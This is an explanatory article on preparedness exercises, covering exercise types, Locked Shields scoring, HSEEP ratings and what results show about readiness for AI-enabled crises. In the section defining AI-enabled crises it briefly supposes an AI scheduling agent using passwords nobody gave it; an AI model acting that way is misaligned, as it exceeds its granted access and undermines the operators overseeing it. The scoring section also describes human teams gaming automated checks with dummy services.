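# Preparedness exercises as evidence of readiness for AI-enabled crises

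## Kinds of exercise and what a result can show

A preparedness exercise is a rehearsal for an emergency such as a flood, an epidemic or a cyberattack. The people who would have to respond work through an imagined emergency by talking about it or carrying out part of the response, while others watch and take notes. The main American doctrine on exercises, *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* (2020), defines an exercise as any event that uses discussion or action to develop, assess or validate plans, policies, procedures and capabilities. Afterwards the organisers usually write an after-action report, which describes what happened and gives findings and recommendations. They also assign corrective actions, which are changes meant to fix the weaknesses they saw.

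Governments use the results as evidence too. The UK government's *Government Cyber Security Policy* refers departments to an assessment framework in which testing and exercising is one way to demonstrate cyber resilience. Such evidence is meant to establish readiness, which is the ability of an organisation or country to respond well enough to a crisis that has not yet happened. No one can observe readiness directly, so anyone who claims it on the basis of an exercise is inferring what people would do in real conditions from what they did in artificial ones.

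The Cabinet Office's *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024), written for the British government's own emergency planners, says that preparation for a risk counts as reliable only once an exercise has shown it to be workable. It also cautions that exercising does not predict the future exactly. A plan that nobody has exercised deserves little trust, but a plan that has succeeded in an exercise does not necessarily deserve much.

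### From seminar to live fire

Seminars are the least realistic kind of exercise and are close to lectures. Presenters or a panel explain plans, authorities and procedures to a group of any size, under loose time limits, and the audience contributes little. Nobody responds to anything, so there is almost no performance to judge.

A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants say what they would do in a scenario but do not carry it out. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA (2023), suggests 25 to 30 players for a discussion in a single group and asks for people with the authority to speak for their organisations. Its template allows four hours. *Guide to Test, Training, and Exercise Programs for IT Plans and Capabilities* (Grance, Nolan and colleagues, 2006) gives a usual range of two to eight hours, or two to four for senior staff. The scenario stays fixed in the simplest tabletops,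 but in more advanced ones the organisers move it on with injects, which are pieces of news or tasks given to the players. FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, course material from the US emergency management agency, mentions written messages, simulated telephone calls and videotapes as forms these can take. According to Dark Reading's *Why demand for tabletop exercises is growing*, a tabletop can cost less than $50,000, and sometimes much less, while some of the more elaborate cyber drills cost hundreds of thousands.

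In an operations-based exercise, people carry out response tasks. The smallest kind is the drill, in which staff of one organisation practise one function, such as evacuating a building. A drill lasts about as long as the task, though WHO notes that some drills repeat the task several times in quick succession. Evaluators can compare the result with an established standard, so a drill gives unusually clear evidence, but only about the function practised.

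A functional exercise puts the people who manage a response into their roles in real time. Moulsdale, Turner and colleagues (2021), in *Simulation exercises in public health settings*, describe it as a way to explore coordination within and between emergency operations centres. Staff take calls, write situation reports and issue orders, but the organisers usually simulate the ambulances and soldiers that would carry them out. The World Health Organization's Polaris II had much in common with a functional exercise. WHO (2026) describes national teams working through the activation of their incident management systems, and Radio Algérie's *WHO Conducts Exercise Simulating a New Pandemic* reports that the exercise lasted two days and involved 26 countries and 600 experts.

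In a full-scale exercise, several agencies send people and equipment, such as ambulances, to an often large site and act as if the incident were real. They use enough props and special effects that the organisers have to watch for injuries. The exercise takes as long as the part of the response it covers, because vehicles have to travel on real roads, so participants cannot skip ahead to the next day as they can in a tabletop exercise.

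The cyber equivalent is the live-fire exercise, in which blue teams defend working computer systems against real attacks by red teams inside an isolated network. A white team controls and judges the exercise. In the largest, Locked Shields, 16 teams faced about 8,000 attacks over two days, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026).

Sources use these names differently. Grance and colleagues reserve "test" for computer systems and treat a full-scale exercise as the largest sort of functional exercise. Ottis (2024), in *Learning from Cybersecurity Exercises*, classifies Locked Shields as both full-scale and live-fire. Checking what the players did is safer than relying on the label.

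The order of realism is also rough, because every kind of exercise has its own artificialities, meaning conditions that would not hold in a real crisis. A live-fire exercise has real attacks, but everyone knows when it will start. An unannounced test, whose subjects do not know it is happening, removes that artificiality. A tabletop has no attacks, but the minister who would make the decision may take part, while a full-scale exercise may have to use a stand-in.

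### Training, testing and exploring

The Cabinet Office considers "what is the exercise for?" the most important question a planner can ask. An exercise can train people, test a capability or explore an unfamiliar problem, and often attempts all three. In one set of sample objectives from the British guidance, an exercise on an imagined environmental catastrophe would test whether a national crisis cell can run at full capacity for 48 hours, give operations-centre staff practice in working with other agencies, and improve everyone's understanding of what such an accident would do.

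Each purpose requires conditions that undermine the others. People who run training help the trainees by briefing them beforehand, setting a difficulty they can learn from, and stepping in when the discussion goes wrong. CISA expects the facilitator of a tabletop to guide players "toward sound decisions", which is a sensible way to teach. But when the players reach a sound decision, some of the credit belongs to the facilitator, and nobody will be guiding them in the real event. The specimen after-action report in *Exercising Best Practice* (2024), a set of British templates, states that the tabletop was not a test of anyone's competence, so reading such a report as a test result contradicts its own terms. The same caution applies to more realistic formats. Ottis describes the focus of Locked Shields as training defenders and improving international collaboration, even though the organisers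 score most of it.

In a test, the organisers have to withhold help from participants. They fix the task and the standard in advance, keep conditions the same for everyone, and let people fail. This often makes a test poor training, because a team that goes wrong in the first hour may learn nothing for the rest of the day. A test is also a poor way to explore an unfamiliar problem, because no one has written a standard for it yet.

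Exploration has the opposite difficulty. Suppose officials spend three hours disagreeing about who may order a company to switch off an AI system. As exploration, this is a success because the government has found a gap in its law. It isn't a failed test, though it looks like one, because the officials had no plan to follow. The exercise is also weak training, since whatever the group settled on may be the wrong thing to practise.

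The same result can be good or bad news depending on the exercise's purpose. A flawless performance is welcome in a test, but the Cabinet Office treats an exercise that demonstrates a perfect plan as probably a waste, because the organisers could have exercised something that needed it. Counting the weaknesses found doesn't measure readiness either, because a ministry that lists thirty in its after-action report may have looked harder than one that lists three.

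### Four steps from a result to readiness

Even with a single, clear purpose, getting from a result to a claim of readiness takes four assumptions:

1. The score reflects how well the players performed.
2. The players represent the organisation.
3. The scenario resembles the crisis.
4. The organisation fixes the weaknesses, and keeps the strengths, until the crisis comes.

("Score" covers ratings and written findings as well as points.) Together, the four assumptions determine a result's predictive validity, which is how well it forecasts performance in a real event. The claim needs all four to hold, so it can be doubtful even when each one is fairly safe. Someone who is 80 per cent sure of each, and who treats them as independent, should be only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41 per cent sure that all four hold. They are probably not independent, since an organisation that chooses its players carefully is likely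 to follow up its corrective actions too, so the true figure may be higher.

An invented example shows why these doubts arise. A health ministry holds a four-hour tabletop exercise with 28 players. In the first half, set on a Tuesday morning, eleven hospitals lose access to their patient records. By the second half, set on Wednesday, the attackers have published some of the records, and ambulances are bypassing the affected hospitals for others further away. The evaluators conclude that the ministry met four of its five objectives, and the minister tells parliament that the country is ready for a cyberattack on its hospitals.

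One of the four objectives was to alert every hospital within an hour. The evaluators marked it as met because the head of operations said, correctly, that the duty officer would send the alert. No one actually sent one. CISA asks evaluators to document how far a discussion conforms to existing plans, and the mark is fair by that measure because the head of operations knows the plan. But the mark does not show that the duty officer can find the distribution list, or that the list works when the hospitals' email is down. The players also had no time pressure, as is normal in this format, and one fluent speaker may have answered for a room of people who did not know. With little extra effort, the ministry could make the mark stronger evidence of readiness by collecting written answers before the discussion starts or by telephoning the duty officer.

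An exercise's result also depends on who takes part. Moulsdale and colleagues describe the usual participants as senior staff or their deputies, selected by function. The ministry followed that practice, so its 28 players were mostly directors, with two hospital managers representing all the hospitals. On the night of a real attack, whoever was on shift would make the first decisions. Grance and colleagues advise exercising senior and operational teams separately and then together, which would at least include the staff missing here. The British specimen scenario in *Exercising Best Practice* instead makes senior managers unavailable, so that the players have to find out whether anyone else has the authority to decide. The choice of players can also make a ministry look less ready than it is. CISA advises that members of the exercise planning team should not play, and in a small ministry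 those may be the people who know the emergency plan best.

The scenario was simpler than a real attack might be. The facilitator accurately told the players which hospitals had lost their records, and the ministry's telephones worked. When the players decided to disconnect the other hospitals from the shared network, the attackers did not respond, because Wednesday's events were already on the slides. A real attack might have come through a supplier that all the hospitals use, and the ministry might have spent most of Tuesday unsure whether it was an attack. Organisers make such simplifications so that the scenario serves the exercise's objectives, and Moulsdale and colleagues recommend that players fill gaps in it from experience and judgement instead of challenging it. This keeps the discussion moving, but it also means that some of the exercise's resemblance to a real crisis comes from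 the players.

Finally, exercise results go out of date. The after-action report recorded that the ministry had no paper procedure for laboratory results, and assigned someone to write one. Suppose the attack comes eighteen months later, when the contact list is up to date, the paper procedure is still waiting for funding, and the head of operations, whose knowledge earned the mark for the alert, has moved to another job. The Cabinet Office asks organisations to implement improvements or at least track the work, which would let the ministry know which faults remained. The minister still could not keep citing the original result, because it would describe an organisation with somewhat different people and faults, and could as easily understate the ministry's current readiness as overstate it.

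Failure in an exercise is generally better evidence of how a real crisis would go than success is, because most of an exercise's artificial features make it easier than the real event. If officials in a quiet room, with the plan open in front of them, cannot establish who may take a hospital offline, they will probably do no better in a crisis at three in the morning. There are exceptions, since the one person who knew the answer may not have been invited to the exercise.

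### What makes a crisis AI-enabled

An AI-enabled crisis is an emergency in which AI is the attacker's tool, acts without authorisation, or fails in a service that people depend on. In the hospitals' case, criminals might use AI to find flaws in the records system and write convincing messages to nurses. An AI agent that schedules operations might use passwords that nobody gave it, with no criminal involved. A triage system that forty hospitals share might rank patients wrongly after an update. The definition leaves out slow harms, such as the gradual loss of clinical skills, and emergencies in which AI only helps the responders.

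These forms of crisis can overlap, but they call for different people. If there is an attacker, the police have someone to pursue. If an agent is acting without authorisation, the company that built or runs it may be the only party able to stop it or explain what it is doing. If a service fails, the urgent question may be whether hospitals can work without it. A tabletop exercise about one form is therefore limited evidence of readiness for the others, even leaving aside any special properties of AI.

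Four properties of AI-enabled crises matter for exercises: speed, scale, adaptation and unfamiliarity. All four mainly weaken the assumption that the scenario resembles the crisis.

An exercise may not match the speed or scale of a real attack. If the players take forty minutes to respond to an inject and an automated attack would finish in ten, the exercise has measured the quality of a decision that would have come too late. In FEMA's account of an advanced tabletop, the facilitator usually introduces problems one at a time. Plans for mutual aid assume that the neighbouring hospital still has its records. Neither condition would hold in an attack on every hospital at once, or on hospitals, banks and telephone companies together.

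Adaptation is harder to stage. HSEEP describes how controllers of functional exercises work from a master list of events, partly to keep the players' activity within set boundaries. Such a list cannot capture an opponent that changes its method whenever the defenders change theirs. Organisers can get closer with a game, in which they may decide the consequences of each move as it happens, or with a human red team, though neither necessarily reproduces how an AI system would behave.

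When a threat is unfamiliar, the organisers of an exercise do not know what they have left out. The Cabinet Office suggests that scenario writers practise on historical cases, which for floods go back centuries. When a crisis has few precedents, the writers have to draw on other crises they know, and so do players who fill gaps in the scenario from experience.

The other assumptions are also weaker, because evaluators have no established plan to compare a performance with, the AI developer may not take part, and lessons may go out of date as the systems change. An organisation can address these problems by writing a plan, inviting the developer and repeating the exercise. It can also check that these steps have worked, whereas nobody can check a scenario against a crisis that has not happened.

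Much of a crisis response does not depend on what caused the crisis. The US Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) builds exercises around capabilities, many of which apply to more than one kind of crisis. A hospital ward that has practised prescribing on paper can do it whether a criminal, a rogue AI agent or a faulty update made its electronic records unavailable, so a conventional ransomware exercise is decent evidence of readiness for that task. It is much weaker evidence of whether a ministry would know when to stop trusting its own telephones or the AI system that sorts its incoming reports.

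## How Locked Shields scores cyber defence teams

Most preparedness exercises end in a written report. Locked Shields, the annual live-fire exercise run by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE) in Tallinn, also gives each team a points total. Whether that total measures readiness depends on what the organisers award points for and who plays. People can easily assume it does, because every team defends the same kind of network and one of them comes first.

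### The exercise

Mäses, Maennel and Brilingaitė (2022) describe the Locked Shields scenario in *Trends and challenges for balanced scoring in cybersecurity exercises*, a study that draws on their years of helping to organise the exercise. Berylia and Crimsonia are fictional island states in the northern Atlantic, and tension between them has led to cyberattacks on Berylia's critical infrastructure and to information warfare on simulated social media. The red team attacks on behalf of Crimsonia. Each blue team plays a rapid-response team that has come to help Berylia, and takes charge of its own copy of a network that includes office workstations and systems controlling physical equipment.

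The blue teams get one day to explore their networks. Two days of attacks follow, each with two phases. During the attacks, each team has to keep services running, limit the damage, investigate incidents, write reports and answer legal and media injects. Ottis, who has served on the white team throughout the series, adds that all teams start from identical conditions, may not attack anyone and may not disconnect their systems from the network.

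The first exercise, in 2010, had 60 participants from four countries. In 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *From 60 to 4,000* (2025), about 4,000 people from 41 countries formed 17 teams and defended more than 8,000 systems against more than 8,000 attacks. The 2026 exercise was about the same size, with more than 4,000 participants from 41 countries, according to Kovacs's *Locked Shields 2026* (2026). Each of its 16 teams faced about 500 attacks if the red team divided them evenly. Totals are hard to compare across years because the systems change. In 2026, for example, CCDCOE added an election system.

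### Where the points come from

Every blue team starts with points and loses some when things go wrong. The organisers could instead start teams at zero and award points for each success. Mäses and colleagues consider the two methods mathematically equal, but cite research suggesting that the prospect of a loss motivates people more than the prospect of a gain.

Blue teams lose points for downtime in two ways. A scoring program checks at short, regular intervals whether each service is available, and deducts more for an important service than for a minor one. Pihelgas (2019), who designed and built the program, describes it in *Design and Implementation of an Availability Scoring System for Cyber Defence Exercises*. A user simulation team also plays the people who depend on the network and regularly tests a list of functions by hand. When something doesn't work, the testers open a ticket,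 and the blue team loses more points the longer the ticket stays open.

Teams also lose points when the red team steals data or alters a system, for example by defacing a website. The red team attacks web applications, the network and the "client side", which means getting in through a user. For a client-side attack, it asks a simulated user to open a malicious file, on the assumption that somebody has already fallen for the trick. The score therefore does not measure whether a country's staff would fall for a convincing message, and AI makes such messages easier for attackers to write.

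In 2022 the organisers gave uptime and attacks equal weight. If attacks had counted for more, a team could have scored well by taking its systems offline, where they could not be attacked. The rules forbid disconnecting, but a team can still be tempted to set its defences so strictly that they also block legitimate users. The red team usually leaves attacks on availability to the very end, so Mäses and colleagues attribute most lost uptime to the defenders' overprotective measures.

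Tammsoo (2026), in *Evaluating Blue Team TTPs Against Cyber Threats*, found examples of this when he interviewed members of four of the 18 teams from 2024 and compared their accounts with the official results. One team's security settings blocked remote access to some of its own machines. The winning team lost usability points because its web application firewall filtered out too many connections.

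The points a team loses for a failing service do not rise in proportion to the downtime. Before 2021 the organisers used an exponential curve, and then they switched to a Richards curve, or generalised logistic function, which is shaped like an S. The shape is supposed to follow the patience of users, who hardly mind a short outage, then quickly become frustrated, and in the end don't care whether a nearly useless service works 5 or 10 per cent of the time. In its general form, the curve is:

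L(d) = A + (K − A) / (1 + Q·e^(−B·d))^(1/ν)

Here d can stand for the percentage of time a service is down and L for the share of its points that the team loses. A and K are the lowest and highest possible losses, B sets how steep the rise is, Q sets where the rise occurs, and ν sets how lopsided the curve is. With the invented values A = 0, K = 1, ν = 1, B = 0.1 and Q = e⁵ ≈ 148, a team loses a further 12 per cent of the points for a service when the service's downtime rises from 45 to 50 per cent, but less than a further 1 per cent when it rises from 5 to 10 per cent or from 90 to 95.

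Mäses and colleagues say more research is needed on whether the curve matches what real users feel. It also seems a poor fit for some systems in the exercise. People tolerate a short website outage, but an air defence system that is down for 5 per cent of the time may be down when the aircraft arrive. A team also gains little by restoring a service that has been down nearly all day, although one working hour might matter a great deal in a real emergency.

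The remaining categories cover investigation and communication. In forensics, specialists search data files for traces of the attackers and enter their findings into a system that marks most answers automatically. In each phase, the team submits one situation report and one report on the threats it has seen. It also answers legal questions and deals with the media, sometimes in live interviews. Human evaluators grade the reports and the legal and media work.

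Locked Shields evaluators grade each task on a scale from 0 to 12. The scale began as a compromise between groups of evaluators who wanted two, three or four levels, and it can accommodate all of them: a three-level scale becomes 0, 6 and 12, and a four-level scale becomes 0, 4, 8 and 12. The system then converts each grade into points according to the task's importance. In earlier years, evaluators awarded points directly, so a reader might have taken 1,600 points for a better result than 350, even if the first was out of 3,200 and the second out of 360. Separate grades let an analyst see that the first team did half of an important task while the second did nearly all of a small one.

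If evaluators give no points for a late report, a team that understood the situation but submitted its report ten minutes late gets the same mark as a team that had no idea what was happening. Mäses and colleagues suggest that some tolerance for lateness would be more realistic, because a real team leader might be late for a good reason, such as checking that services are running again.

Technical tasks usually carry 65 to 75 per cent of the weight, and the reports, legal and media tasks carry the remaining 25 to 35 per cent. The organisers set the exact weights each year. They also deduct points when a team resets a compromised machine, and they can add or remove points at their discretion, for instance to compensate a team for a fault in the exercise's infrastructure.

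Some of this may be out of date, because CCDCOE's *Locked Shields 2025 Showcased Nations' Commitment to Defending Cyberspace* (2025) announced "a redesigned scoring system rewarding collaboration and resilience" without explaining how it works. The older structure seems to have lasted through 2024, since Ottis described the same automated checks, user checks and separate scores that November, and the official results that Tammsoo reproduces have matching categories. Since then the organisers may have changed the weights or the uptime curve, added points for helping other teams, or begun to credit teams for recovering quickly. The combination of automated and human checks is more likely to have survived, because any new system would face the problem it solves, but this is a guess.

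### Similar totals from different teams

Mäses and colleagues compare three blue teams with very similar total scores. Two kept their services running much better than the third, which was much better at stopping the red team's attacks. The third team's services suffered most likely because of its own defensive measures. A government might prefer either of the first two teams to defend a power grid and the third to defend a classified archive, but it could not make that choice from the totals.

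The ranking also depends on the weights. Suppose two invented teams, North and South, earn the following percentages of the available points in each category. The last three columns give three sets of weights. All three sets give uptime and attacks equal weight and keep the technical share between 65 and 75 per cent.

| Category | North | South | Weights with 70% technical | Weights with 75% technical | Weights with 65% technical |
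|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 90% | 70% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Attacks | 60% | 80% | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Forensics | 80% | 50% | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| Reports, legal and media | 60% | 70% | 30 | 25 | 35 |
| **North's total** | | | 71 | 72 | 70 |
| **South's total** | | | 71 | 70 | 72 |

With a technical share of 70 per cent, the teams tie on 71 points. For the same performances, North wins by two points if the share is 75 per cent, and South wins by two if it is 65 per cent.

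In the 2024 results that Tammsoo reproduces, a team he calls H finished on 55,069 points, ahead of team F on 54,003. Team F scored higher in all three attack categories and in both availability and usability, but H finished ahead mainly because it earned 4,994 more points for legal work and 2,196 more for forensics. If the organisers had cut the weight of legal work by 22 per cent and both teams had performed as they did, F would have finished ahead.

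The winning team, P, beat team J by 526 points, less than 1 per cent of its total. The organisers had narrowed the gap by 592 points through discretionary scoring, taking 425 points from P and giving 167 to J. A margin this small does not show that one team was better prepared than the other.

A reader could also misjudge what makes up the totals. Legal work, strategic communication and the two kinds of report supplied about 58 per cent of the average team's total in 2024, although technical tasks are meant to make up most of the score. This is probably because attacks appear in these results only as deductions. A team that stopped every attack would have zeros in those columns, so its defence would add nothing visible to its total.

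### How scores can mislead

An automated check can establish that a service responds, but not that anybody can use it. A team can exploit this by setting up a dummy service that returns the response the scoring program checks for but does nothing useful. A team might also quietly restrict the simulated users' access. The organisers look for such tricks through the human checks and impose special penalties for them. This probably catches the crude cases, but a team keeps any points it gains from a trick that nobody discovers.

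Teams have a motive to play for points. When the organisers tried to withhold the general ranking in 2021, most blue teams posted their totals in a shared chat, which let them compile the table themselves. Some participants also want to know more about how the scoring works. In a 2022 survey with a response rate of roughly 10 per cent, 93 per cent of respondents said they would recommend the exercise to colleagues. Only 13 per cent of 238 respondents commented on the scoring. Among the blue team members who did, the most common concern was clarity and transparency, which accounted for 42 per cent of comments, or about 13 people.

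Mäses and colleagues accept that transparency matters, but see an advantage in concealing some details because this lets the organisers deal with unexpected situations. Publishing every detail would also make it easier to design a dummy service.

A team can benefit from knowing how the exercise works without cheating. In 2024, Team F isolated its web applications instead of trying to patch every hole in them. It assumed that the red team already knew every weakness, so closing 19 of 20 would be no better than closing none. Isolation kept the applications running and stopped attackers from getting any further, but left the applications open to defacement and data leaks. This was sensible under the rules of Locked Shields, but a real attacker might know about only three of the 20 weaknesses, in which case patching 19 would very probably stop him. Members of the winning team had a related complaint,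 that the reports the evaluators wanted differed from the ones team members wrote in their real work.

Mäses and colleagues acknowledge that the organisers cannot treat all teams equally, because some red team members are more experienced and can carry out more sophisticated attacks. The organisers hold workshops beforehand to bring the attackers to a similar level, and the red team follows a plan with timed objectives. Both should make the attacks more even, but some of the difference between two blue teams' losses will still come from who attacked them. The organisers could estimate how much by swapping attackers between teams halfway through and comparing the losses before and after.

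The totals are even harder to read as national results, because most of the leading teams combine countries and the combinations change. The three highest-scoring teams of 2025 were Germany with Singapore, Poland with France, and Italy with Slovenia and the Colorado National Guard. LMT's *Latvia-Singapore team claim top spot at NATO's Locked Shields 2026* (2026) reports that Latvia and Singapore came first in 2026, followed by Germany with Austria, Luxembourg and Switzerland, then France with Sweden. Poland, now with the Czech Republic, came fourth, according to CZ Defence's *NÚKIB, as Part of the Polish-Czech Team, Placed Fourth in Locked Shields* (2026).

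Germany, Singapore, France and Poland all finished near the top in both years, each with new partners in the second. This is some evidence that those countries send skilled participants. With results from many years of changing partnerships, a statistician could try to estimate each country's contribution, much as one can rate tennis players who only play doubles. Two years are too few, especially since the systems and perhaps the weights changed between them.

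Even a good estimate would describe the team a country sent, not its defences at home. The four teams that Tammsoo studied had between 118 and 285 members. Teams J and P wanted to win, while team H wanted to give as many people as possible experience of Locked Shields, and 60 to 70 per cent of its members were new. A country that uses the exercise to train beginners may score lower than a less prepared country that sends its best specialists.

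Cooperation has been particularly difficult to score. Max Smeets and Brita Achberger, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Opportunities and Challenges of Military Cyber Exercises*, recall that teams in the early editions could earn extra points for cooperating. The organisers found it hard to measure cooperation meaningfully and to reconcile it with the competition. A team that lends its best analyst to a neighbour weakens itself and helps a rival, and counting the warnings a team shares encourages it to send more, useful or not. The organisers have since made some cooperation unavoidable by connecting parts of the teams' networks, so that neighbours have to open connections to each other to distribute power. The 2025 redesign is another attempt to reward collaboration and will face the same difficulties.

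Connecting the parts of an exercise more closely also creates a scoring problem. Mäses and colleagues imagine two teams that are equally good at crisis communication, but one is much better at protecting its network. In a realistic exercise, that team might avoid the crisis and so get fewer chances to earn communication points. The organisers can give both teams the same media questions regardless of what has happened on their networks, which keeps the comparison fair but makes the exercise less realistic.

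The scores do not measure whether a team would notice a hidden intruder during an ordinary month at work. Smeets and Achberger point out that real attackers may install a back door and use it only many months later. A blue team at Locked Shields knows that its network is full of weaknesses and that the attacks will begin the next day.

### What the scores are good for

Dan Ungureanu, who directed the 2025 exercise, told SecurityWeek that high scores demonstrate strong teamwork, technical expertise and decision-making under pressure. He also said that they "don't directly represent a country's overall cybersecurity readiness", because teams differ in composition and goals each year, the exercise is short, and it does not fully account for national infrastructure or long-term capabilities. His caution is more credible because an exercise director has an incentive to make the results sound important.

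The scores are most useful for comparisons within one year and one category. In 2024 team J lost 679 points to web attacks, team H lost 3,367 and the average team lost 2,576. The attackers' skill may explain some of the variation, but probably not a fivefold difference between J and H. H's members also said they had found the web applications hard to secure.

A category score can also help a team find a specific fault. Team J had written a script to block attacks through users, but nobody ran it because of a misunderstanding, and the team lost points when those attacks succeeded in the first phase. A finding like that is more useful to a ministry than its overall rank, because the ministry can act on it before a real attack.

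The uptime and usability scores probably carry over best to AI-enabled crises, since a team that locks out its own users in Locked Shields may well do so again, whatever the intruder is. The attack scores carry over less well because they reflect how a team coped with one red team's methods and pace. Because every team starts with the same network, the organisers could also compare human defenders with automated ones. Ungureanu said that the organisers' research was moving towards a fully automated blue team.

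A country could get stronger evidence of its own readiness by entering the same permanent unit every year, at its normal size and with its normal tools, and asking it to work as it does at home. The country would then compare the unit's result in each category with that year's average. The unit might well rank lower than a team of specialists picked for the occasion, but its scores would measure the people who would actually be on duty.

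## How evaluators rate tabletop and field exercises

Most exercises have no scoring program like the one in Locked Shields, so their results depend on evaluators, who watch the players, take notes and afterwards judge how well each task went. In the United States, the standard procedure is HSEEP, the federal exercise program. Its guidance first appeared in 2002, according to DHS's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2007). The current edition dates from February 2020, when FEMA's *NIMS Alert 03-20* (2020) presented it as "a consistent approach" for everyone who runs exercises. *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a Federal Register notice, invited comments on the program's documentation until August 2026.

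The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) mostly standardises procedure. Two organisations that follow it go through the same stages and fill in similar forms, but they can give the same rating to quite different performances.

### From an objective to a rating

Planners turn their leaders' priorities into a few objectives. Suppose the invented health ministry follows its tabletop with an operations-based exercise, in which the duty officer actually sends the alert. One objective is to alert all 40 hospitals within an hour. The planners link it to a capability, such as operational communications, and list the critical tasks, which are the steps needed to meet the objective. Here the duty officer must recognise the attack, get permission to send an alert, find the contact list, write the message, send it and confirm that each hospital has received it.

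The planners put all of this into an exercise evaluation guide, a form with space for notes and a rating. An evaluator who knows emergency communications sits near the duty officer with the form and writes down when each task happens.

Afterwards the evaluators compare notes and look for the root cause of each problem. If four hospitals got the alert late because the contact list still had a retired manager's number, the ministry could simply correct the number. But the root cause might be that updating the list is nobody's job, in which case the next retirement will cause the same delay. The evaluators then choose one of four ratings, which *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP)* distinguishes roughly as follows:

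| Rating | Did the players achieve the objective? | What else the evaluators saw |
|---|---|---|
| Performed without challenges | Yes | No harm to other activities, no added safety risk, no departure from plans or laws |
| Performed with some challenges | Yes | The same, but with room to work better or faster |
| Performed with major challenges | Yes | Harm to other activities, added safety risk, or a departure from plans or laws |
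| Unable to be performed | No | A shortfall of any size |

The ratings go into the after-action report, together with strengths and areas for improvement. FEMA combines this report with an improvement plan, which lists the corrective actions. Each action has an owner and a deadline, but the owner may not carry it out.

The World Health Organization's guidance for public health exercises follows a similar cycle of objectives, observation, debriefing and follow-up. WHO treats exercises as one source of evidence alongside countries' annual self-reports, visits by outside experts and reviews of real outbreaks. *Use of simulation in full-scale exercises for response to disasters*, a review of 20 studies published in English from 2001 to 2021, adopted WHO's definition of a full-scale exercise. A shared definition helps reviewers collect similar exercises, but it doesn't put their results on a common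 scale.

### What a rating leaves out

Three of the four HSEEP ratings mean that the players achieved the objective. "Performed with major challenges" means that they succeeded but caused some problems or risks, though a minister might read it as a failure. If the objective is to alert all 40 hospitals within an hour and four receive the alert ten minutes late, a strict evaluator would give the ministry the lowest rating, the same as if it had sent no alert at all. A more lenient evaluator might decide that the ministry had essentially achieved the objective and rate it one or even two levels higher.

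Evaluators also use the same ratings whether players discuss a task or perform it, so comparing a tabletop with an operations-based exercise can be misleading. The top rating may mean only that the players described the alert correctly, as in the ministry's tabletop.

Different organisations also set different targets. A ministry that gives itself three hours to alert its hospitals is more likely to get the top rating than one that gives itself an hour, even if the second ministry is faster. Jackson (2008), in *The Problem of Measuring Emergency Preparedness*, observed that HSEEP gave considerable guidance on evaluating individual exercises, but that it was much harder to draw conclusions beyond the scenario exercised. Organisations could make comparison easier by agreeing on a few targets and using them in every exercise, but they would then have fewer targets that suit their own plans.

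The ratings also do not adjust for the difficulty of the scenario, as diving scores do for the difficulty of the dive. A ministry that alerts every hospital on a Tuesday morning, with its telephones and email working, gets the top rating. A ministry that misses four hospitals at three in the morning, with its email down, gets the bottom rating, although it may well be better prepared.

A good multiplier for difficulty would be hard to devise because nobody knows how much harder it is to send an alert when email fails. Evaluators could at least record the conditions beside the rating: the hour, how much notice players had, which systems were down and how many people needed help. Scale matters especially because, as Jackson points out, an organisation that can evacuate 50 people on one bus is not necessarily ready to do it a thousand times over.

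Finally, a rating describes one attempt, which is too few to show that a task is reliable. A task that works only half the time will still succeed in about half of all exercises, and the after-action report on a success will look the same as if the task always worked. The ministry would need about 59 successes in a row to be 95 per cent confident that the duty officer's alert works at least 95 per cent of the time. An alert that worked exactly 95 per cent of the time would have only about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding 59 times in a row (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The ministry could run 59 weekly tests in a little over a year, but holding 59 full-scale exercises would be impractical.

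### Whether evaluators agree

A rating is more credible if a second evaluator, watching the same players, would have given the same one. Researchers often measure this with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement matters when most ratings are good. Suppose two evaluators each give the top rating to 90 per cent of tasks without looking at what the players do. If all the lower ratings count as one category, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of tasks by chance, which gives a kappa of 0. If they agreed on 91 per cent of tasks while still giving the top rating to 90 per cent each, their kappa would be only 0.5.

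Kaji and Lewis (2008) tested agreement between observers at a disaster drill in Los Angeles, using a hospital evaluation tool that Johns Hopkins University had developed for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Some pairs of observers agreed well and others poorly, so a hospital's rating depended partly on who observed it. The agency's summary, *Studies evaluate hospital disaster drill tools*, also describes a comparison of the tool with an on-site survey and an analysis of video recordings. The tool's results correlated more strongly with the video analysis than with the survey, probably because the tool and the video analysis both looked closely at teamwork and communication, while the survey covered materials and staff. This is some evidence that observers can detect real differences in teamwork. However, a well-stocked hospital with poor communication could look well or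 badly prepared depending on the method.

Other studies are narrower than they may appear. In *Providing telenursing care for victims*, two evaluators independently rated six tabletop drills at teaching hospitals, and the researchers calculated kappa for the pair. That is a sensible way to check a new checklist, but two people and six drills are too few to show how well evaluators in general would agree. *Developing and psychometric testing of the evaluation tool for disaster exercises design* reports an internal consistency of 0.89 for a tool that assesses how well organisers have designed an exercise. Internal consistency measures whether scores on a form's items tend to rise and fall together. A single evaluator could produce a high figure by marking every item to match a strong first impression, so the figure is little evidence that two evaluators would agree. The paper also reports the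 tool's stability as 0.90 in the text but 0.72 in a table, which would be much less reassuring.

Beerens and Tehler (2016) reviewed the wider literature in *Scoping the field of disaster exercise evaluation*. They found that lessons from exercises come mainly from observations and post-exercise debriefings, and that the field lacked a comprehensive base of knowledge. Beerens later examined Dutch evaluations in his thesis, *Improving disaster response evaluations*. He concluded that few studies deal with exercise evaluation, that it is unclear whether current evaluations achieve their purpose, and that most evaluation documents do not justify their choice of methods.

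None of this shows that evaluators generally judge badly. A retired fire chief who watches a command post for six hours may understand its weaknesses very well. But a government that relies on her rating usually has no evidence that another chief would have agreed. It could get some cheaply by assigning two evaluators to each of the most important tasks and having them record their ratings before discussing them.

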